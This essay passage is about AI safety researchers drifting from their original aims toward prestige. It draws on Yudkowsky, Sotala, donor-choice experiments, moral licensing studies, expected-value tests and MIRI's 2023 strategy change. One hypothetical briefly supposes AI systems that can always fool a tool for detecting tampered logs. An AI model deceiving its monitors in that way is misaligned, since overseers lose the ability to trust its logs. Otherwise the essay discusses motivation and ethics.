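In his 2007 essay *Lost Purposes*, Yudkowsky says he rarely notices people "losing track of plans they devised themselves". Someone who wants chocolate, for example, opens her car door so that she can drive to the supermarket. If the supermarket has no chocolate, she doesn't stand around opening and closing the car door. Yudkowsky thinks organisations lose track of their purposes far more often, because they can reward only what they can measure now. One Soviet shoe factory exceeded its quota by making lots of tiny shoes, and the officials above it didn't look too closely because they wanted to report full quotas too.

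However, the shopper finds out within half an hour whether there is any chocolate, while the researcher won't know even after forty years whether she has achieved her aim. The organisations she works for also have to measure something, so her funder may count reports and her manager may count finished tests. Yudkowsky says that each link between an action and its consequence is one more chance for intention to go astray, and a great many links lie between one of her audits and the survival of humanity.

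The researcher didn't devise the whole plan herself, either. Yudkowsky quotes the Japanese swordsman Miyamoto Musashi, who taught that a fighter must cut the enemy in the same movement as every parry. He adds that someone who learned fencing from others may not understand why they parry at a given moment, and so won't see when the usual method fails. The researcher learned the archer analogy from a friend, without Antipater's requirement that the archer do everything in his power to hit the target. She could easily keep following the plan carefully when it no longer serves its original aim.

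In *The curse of identity*, Kaj Sotala (2011) gives examples from his own life. As a student, he wanted to help humanity through the arrival of superhuman AI. He taught himself to feel guilty whenever he relaxed, took courses at twice the recommended pace, and burned out. His bachelor's degree took five years, the official target for a bachelor's and a master's together. He then helped found the Finnish Pirate Party and became its spokesman, although he hated talking to strangers on the phone and was bad at quick answers. By the time he handed most of the job over, he had noticeably damaged the party's cause.

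The third example is the closest to the researcher's situation. As a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, Sotala sat beside Yudkowsky to make sure he kept working on a book. Sotala was unhappy because he thought anyone could do the job. A colleague, Anna Salamon, suggested that he might be better suited to it than others because so many people would think anyone could do it and would prefer to do something else.

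In each case, Sotala says, he set himself a goal and his brain reinterpreted it, without his noticing, as doing something that looked like prestigious work for that goal. He supposes that evolution gave us mental modules for impressing others, and that these can take over our conscious aims. His three anecdotes are enough to show that a person can do this to her own plan, but they and his untested evolutionary story don't support his claim that problems of this kind are the biggest humanity has.

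They also show that looking inward may not help her much. Williams's Tristan could notice that he is concerned with his image of himself as a great lover, but Sotala was thinking about the cause the whole time. In the comments, Sotala adds that what matters is what the person herself considers prestigious, which others may not admire. So a researcher who truly despises fame could still fall into the same trap if she wants to be someone who despises it. He warns that a person who notices her taste for prestigious work may start choosing the humblest tasks to prove that she doesn't care about prestige, and then she still isn't choosing by what would help.

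Several readers thought it better to use the desire for prestige than to fight it. One compared it to a government that raises more revenue in the long run from a 10% tax than by taking everything, because people keep working if they benefit from it. Sotala said that just noticing the problem had helped him. He had been struggling to study advanced mathematics because he had come to see it as the most prestigious field, and when he realised this, he felt free to take easier courses and finish his master's degree. He didn't claim to have overcome the problem, and admitted that he was regularly refreshing the page to check for new upvotes on his post.

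### Donors who see the ratings

Psychologists have studied the related question of whether donors who know which option does the most good will choose it. In *Impediments to effective altruism*, Berman, Barasch and colleagues (2018) asked 401 people to imagine either donating $250 to a charity or investing it in a stock. Each person saw 18 options with ratings between 70 and 100 from a website described as extremely accurate. The highest-rated option was chosen by 50.3% of the investors and 32.2% of the donors. Since half the investors didn't pick the highest-rated option either, indifference to the people who need help can't fully explain the donors' choices. But the donors also gave more weight to their personal views, which statistically accounted for their greater tendency to search by type of cause instead of by rating.

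In another of these experiments, people used the ratings more when they imagined having a responsible job. The 419 participants imagined giving money to medical research, either as a private donor or as the president of a research centre. An independent firm had rated arthritis research at 92, heart disease at 86 and cancer at 74. The presidents had about twice the donors' odds of choosing a higher-rated department. Without ratings, over half of both groups chose cancer, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The “Warm Glow” of Giving May Overshadow Doing the Greatest Good*.

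*The many obstacles to effective giving* (Caviola, Schubert and Nemirow, 2020) included a choice very like the researcher's. One charity would certainly save some lives, while another would save more in expectation but might save none. People rated where they would give on a scale from 1 (definitely the first charity) to 7 (definitely the second), and averaged 2.23. After an explanation of why the second charity did more good, the average was 4.07, or roughly "unsure". A separate group got the same explanation but rated which charity was more *effective*, and averaged 5.12. So the explanation changed people's choices substantially, but some of them apparently still preferred the charity they thought would do less good.

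The same researchers let 297 people name any charity in the world to give to. None of the 141 who got no guidance chose one that experts considered highly effective. Of the 156 who learned about GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, 40% did.

The AI safety researcher is less like these donors than like the 181 self-described effective altruists whom Caviola and colleagues also tested. On every task, that group's average was on the effective side of the scale. Without any guidance, 34 of 40 said they would give to a highly effective charity. This partly measures agreement within a movement, since the experts who rated the charities were also involved in effective altruism. The researcher is also closer to the president of the research centre than to the private donor, because reducing the risk is her job.

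In other respects her position is worse. She has to produce her own ratings, which the people in these experiments were given, and she can adjust them without noticing. Her choices also commit her to years of dull or interesting work, while most of theirs were hypothetical. The experiments show that people can know what does the most good and prefer something else. Because they don't follow anyone over time, they don't show that someone who once cared mainly about results gradually stopped.

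People with mixed preferences can still do some good. Joshua Greene and Caviola let donors divide their money between a favourite charity and a very effective one. Harvard Magazine's *Making Charitable Giving More Competent* reports that the effective charity received 55% more when they added more matching funds for people who gave it a larger share. The researcher could divide her week in a similar way, doing the audit from Monday to Thursday and preparing testimony on Fridays. She would then know which work was for her own satisfaction and how much time it took.

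### Whether a good deed excuses a bad one

Sotala also mentions people who behave generously and then feel they have earned the right to be a little selfish, which psychologists call moral licensing. If the effect were strong, the researcher's brave testimony might make her more careless with her tests later.

In a 2001 study by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller, people who had first had a chance to choose a woman or a Black applicant for a job were afterwards more willing to say that a different job would suit a man or a white person better. In a 2009 study by Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues, people who wrote a short story about themselves using words such as "generous" and "kind" then gave an average of $1.07 to charity, while people who used neutral words gave $2.71. The 2009 findings would be worrying for anyone who reflects on her own virtue each evening, but Irene Blanken and colleagues tried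 three times to replicate them, the largest attempt with 940 people, and failed each time.

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, show a similar pattern. According to *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, the first of four earlier meta-analyses found an average effect of 0.31 standard deviations, with larger effects in published studies than in unpublished ones. A recent one found 0.11. *Licensing via Credentials*, a replication of Monin and Miller, describes two attempts to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive results. One left an effect of 0.18. The other gave −0.05, with a margin of error that included zero, so there may be no general effect.

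Even an effect of 0.18 would be small, and most of this research covers two acts close together, not a career. The first of these papers' titles states the main finding, that the effect depends on whether anyone is watching. If so, licensing may have more to do with reputation than with how people privately weigh their good and bad deeds. The researcher therefore has little reason to fear that one brave speech will make her lazy. She has better reason to worry about what she counts as good work, because that can affect her choices for years.

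### Five tests

Since she can't rely on introspection, she needs situations in which someone who still has the original aim would act differently from someone who has lost it. The table lists five, with what an outcome-based, Stoic, virtue-based and duty-based agent would do in each. Real Stoics and Kantians would dispute some of the entries.

| Situation | Outcome-based | Stoic | Virtue-based | Duty-based | Do they agree? |
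|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dull project has more effect but brings no credit | Takes it | Takes it, since fame is indifferent | Takes it, since preferring credit would be vain | Takes it, unless she promised to do the other one | Yes, apart from promises |
| Someone proves that her project is useless | Stops and moves to the next best | Stops, since something has prevented it | Stops and admits it openly | Stops, and warns anyone who relies on it | Yes |
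| A better person is available for her post | Hands over if this does more good overall | Hands over, since an office was never her own | Hands over and helps the newcomer | Hands over once she has kept her commitments | Yes on leaving, less on what she owes next |
| She can help without anyone seeing | Helps, unless publicity would do more good | Helps | Helps | Helps if she owes it, or if it costs her little | Nearly |
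| The odds fall from 1% to 0.01% | Recalculates, and may leave | Keeps preferring survival while it is possible | Asks whether persisting is still sensible | Stays honest, but owes less sacrifice | No |

The rows on which all four agree make the best tests. If she does something that none of them would do, she can't explain it by saying that she has become a Stoic or come to care more about duty.

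Take the dull project. Humanity's chance of survival is 1%, and she has a year to spend. She could write a report on deceptive AI systems that would appear under her name and attract a lot of press, and would raise the chance to 1.002%. Or she could clean up the data that another team uses for its safety tests. That would raise it to 1.006%, and nobody outside the team would ever hear about it. The expected lives saved are

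0.00002 × 8,000,000,000 = 160,000 for the report, and

0.00006 × 8,000,000,000 = 480,000 for the data.

All four agents would clean the data. If she is drawn to the report, she may have a good reason, because a well-known researcher gets meetings with ministers. But those meetings would have to add another 0.004 percentage points, twice as much as the report itself. She could check whether she believes they would by asking if she would advise a colleague to choose the report too.

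She could also imagine the details swapped, so that the data work would make her famous and the report would appear anonymously, with the same effects as before. If she now wants to clean the data, she was choosing based on credit. She could then imagine that the report is the more effective project and still brings the fame. If she feels she ought to turn it down because accepting would look vain, she is in the trap that Sotala describes.

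The proof that her project is useless is harder to accept. Say she has spent three years on her tool for detecting tampered logs and has two years to go. She thought it would raise humanity's chance of survival by 0.008 percentage points, or 640,000 lives in expectation. A colleague now proves that the AI systems it is meant to monitor can always fool it. She could instead spend the next two years on a project worth 0.002 points, or 160,000 lives.

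If the proof is correct, the outcome-based agent stops that day, since the three years are gone either way. The Stoic set out to make the tool work "unless something prevents it", and the proof shows that something does. A virtuous person doesn't mistake persisting at something impossible for courage. The duty-based agent can't have a duty to make the tool work if nobody can make it work. She may have promised her funder to finish it, but a funder who learned the truth would presumably release her.

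It is reasonable for her to check the proof before she stops. If there is a 10% chance that it contains a mistake, the tool is still worth

0.1 × 0.008 = 0.0008 percentage points,

less than half of what the other project offers. She should carry on only if she thinks the proof has more than a 25% chance of being wrong. She should be suspicious of herself if she searches it for errors more carefully than she ever searched the tool, or if she discovers that the tool was really for training students. And although her tool is dead, the cause is not. If her 1% already included the tool's contribution, the chance of survival is now 0.992%, which is no reason to leave AI safety.

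Whether the researcher would stay if the odds fell is a poor test of whether her original aim has been replaced, because the four agents would answer differently for good reasons. Suppose her career multiplies the odds of survival by the same factor wherever they start. At 1% it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, and at 0.01% it saves about 8,000. An outcome-based agent who could save 20,000 people in another job would leave at the lower odds. If the researcher stays, she may have lost her original aim, or she may have been working partly from duty all along. She can't tell which from this test, but she can learn that results aren't her only reason.

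### MIRI's change of strategy

These tests can be applied to MIRI, which in 2023 moved its priorities from technical research to policy and communications. It set out to persuade the major governments to agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI and to explain the danger to a wide audience, while keeping a smaller research programme. If its leaders had come to value dignified research for its own sake after Yudkowsky's 2022 post, one might have expected them to keep it as the priority.

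Its chief executive gave reasons based on results. He and his colleagues had become less hopeful that anyone would solve alignment in time. GPT-4 had impressed some of them more than they expected, and the public and politicians had responded to warnings better than they had predicted. He thought policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but that every other plan they knew of was even less likely to succeed.

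MIRI had changed direction before. Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, assuming that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and by about 2003 the organisation was working on making such AI safe. In December 2020, more than a year before the dignity post, Soares wrote that the research begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main focus. The chief executive wants MIRI to have as little fixed identity as possible, so that it can drop any belief or strategy that turns out to be wrong.

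This suggests that people can talk about dying with dignity and still abandon a project when they think another would do more. The leaders faced something like the second test in the table, although they had lost hope without having a proof. They did what all four agents would do.

It is much weaker evidence of what moved any of them personally. A nonprofit will nearly always justify a new strategy by its expected results, whatever its staff want. The new work is also more visible than the old. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* was the magazine's most visited page for a week, and the chief executive spoke at a forum in the US Senate. People who wanted prestige could therefore have made the same change in strategy as people who wanted to save lives. At least one person at MIRI disagreed with the change, arguing that research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term. A reader predicted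 that the new strategy would achieve little politically and would put people off technical research.

A commenter on *Lost Purposes* advises caution before concluding that an organisation has lost its purpose, because its purpose may not be the one outsiders assume. The same caution applies to concluding that it has kept its purpose.

### Changing the aim on purpose

The researcher could object that she never had just one aim. She went into AI safety because she didn't want people to die, but also because she admired honest scientists and felt she owed something to the field. Adams (1989) recounts Parfit's argument against the theory that a rational person ultimately aims only at her own good. Parfit argued partly that people also want achievement and the good of others for their own sake. His point was about self-interest, but a similar one applies here. If honest work was always one of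 her ultimate aims, giving it some weight in her fifth year is not goal replacement.

Moral uncertainty is another reason to keep several aims. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that consequentialism is correct, and a 40% chance that honesty and promises matter for their own sake. One project would save 500,000 lives in expectation but require her to mislead her colleagues, and another would save 490,000 without deception. She can reasonably choose the second. Philosophers disagree about how to weigh moral theories that don't measure value in the same way, but most proposals would take into account a 40% chance that deception is seriously wrong.

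This doesn't help her defend her testimony. If she chose testifying over the audit, an expected 720,000 more lives would be lost, and the Stoic, the virtuous person and the person of duty would all tell her to do the audit unless she had promised otherwise. Someone unsure which of them is right has even more reason to do what they all recommend.

People also change their aims deliberately, after thinking about them, and they are entitled to. A researcher who has a child may conclude that she has neglected the people closest to her, and take a job that leaves her evenings free. Another may read Kant and decide that telling the public the truth matters more than she used to think.

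The order of events is a fairly good way to tell a revised aim from drift. A person who revises her aim usually has the reason first and changes her conduct afterwards. In the story of the ten years, the researcher was testifying long before she said that somebody had to speak up, which suggests drift. She can also ask whether the reason would have moved her if it had favoured duller work. And she should be able to say what she is giving up, even if that is hard. If she doesn't believe that honest testimony matters enough to give up 720,000 lives for it, she hasn't revised her aim.

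A reason adopted late may still be a good one. If she finds out in her tenth year that she has drifted into testifying, she can decide to keep doing it deliberately. She would then have to tell the funder, who has been paying her to reduce the risk of extinction. Being reluctant to do so wouldn't prove much, since she might lose her grant. But if she can't think how to explain the change, she doesn't yet have a reason for it.
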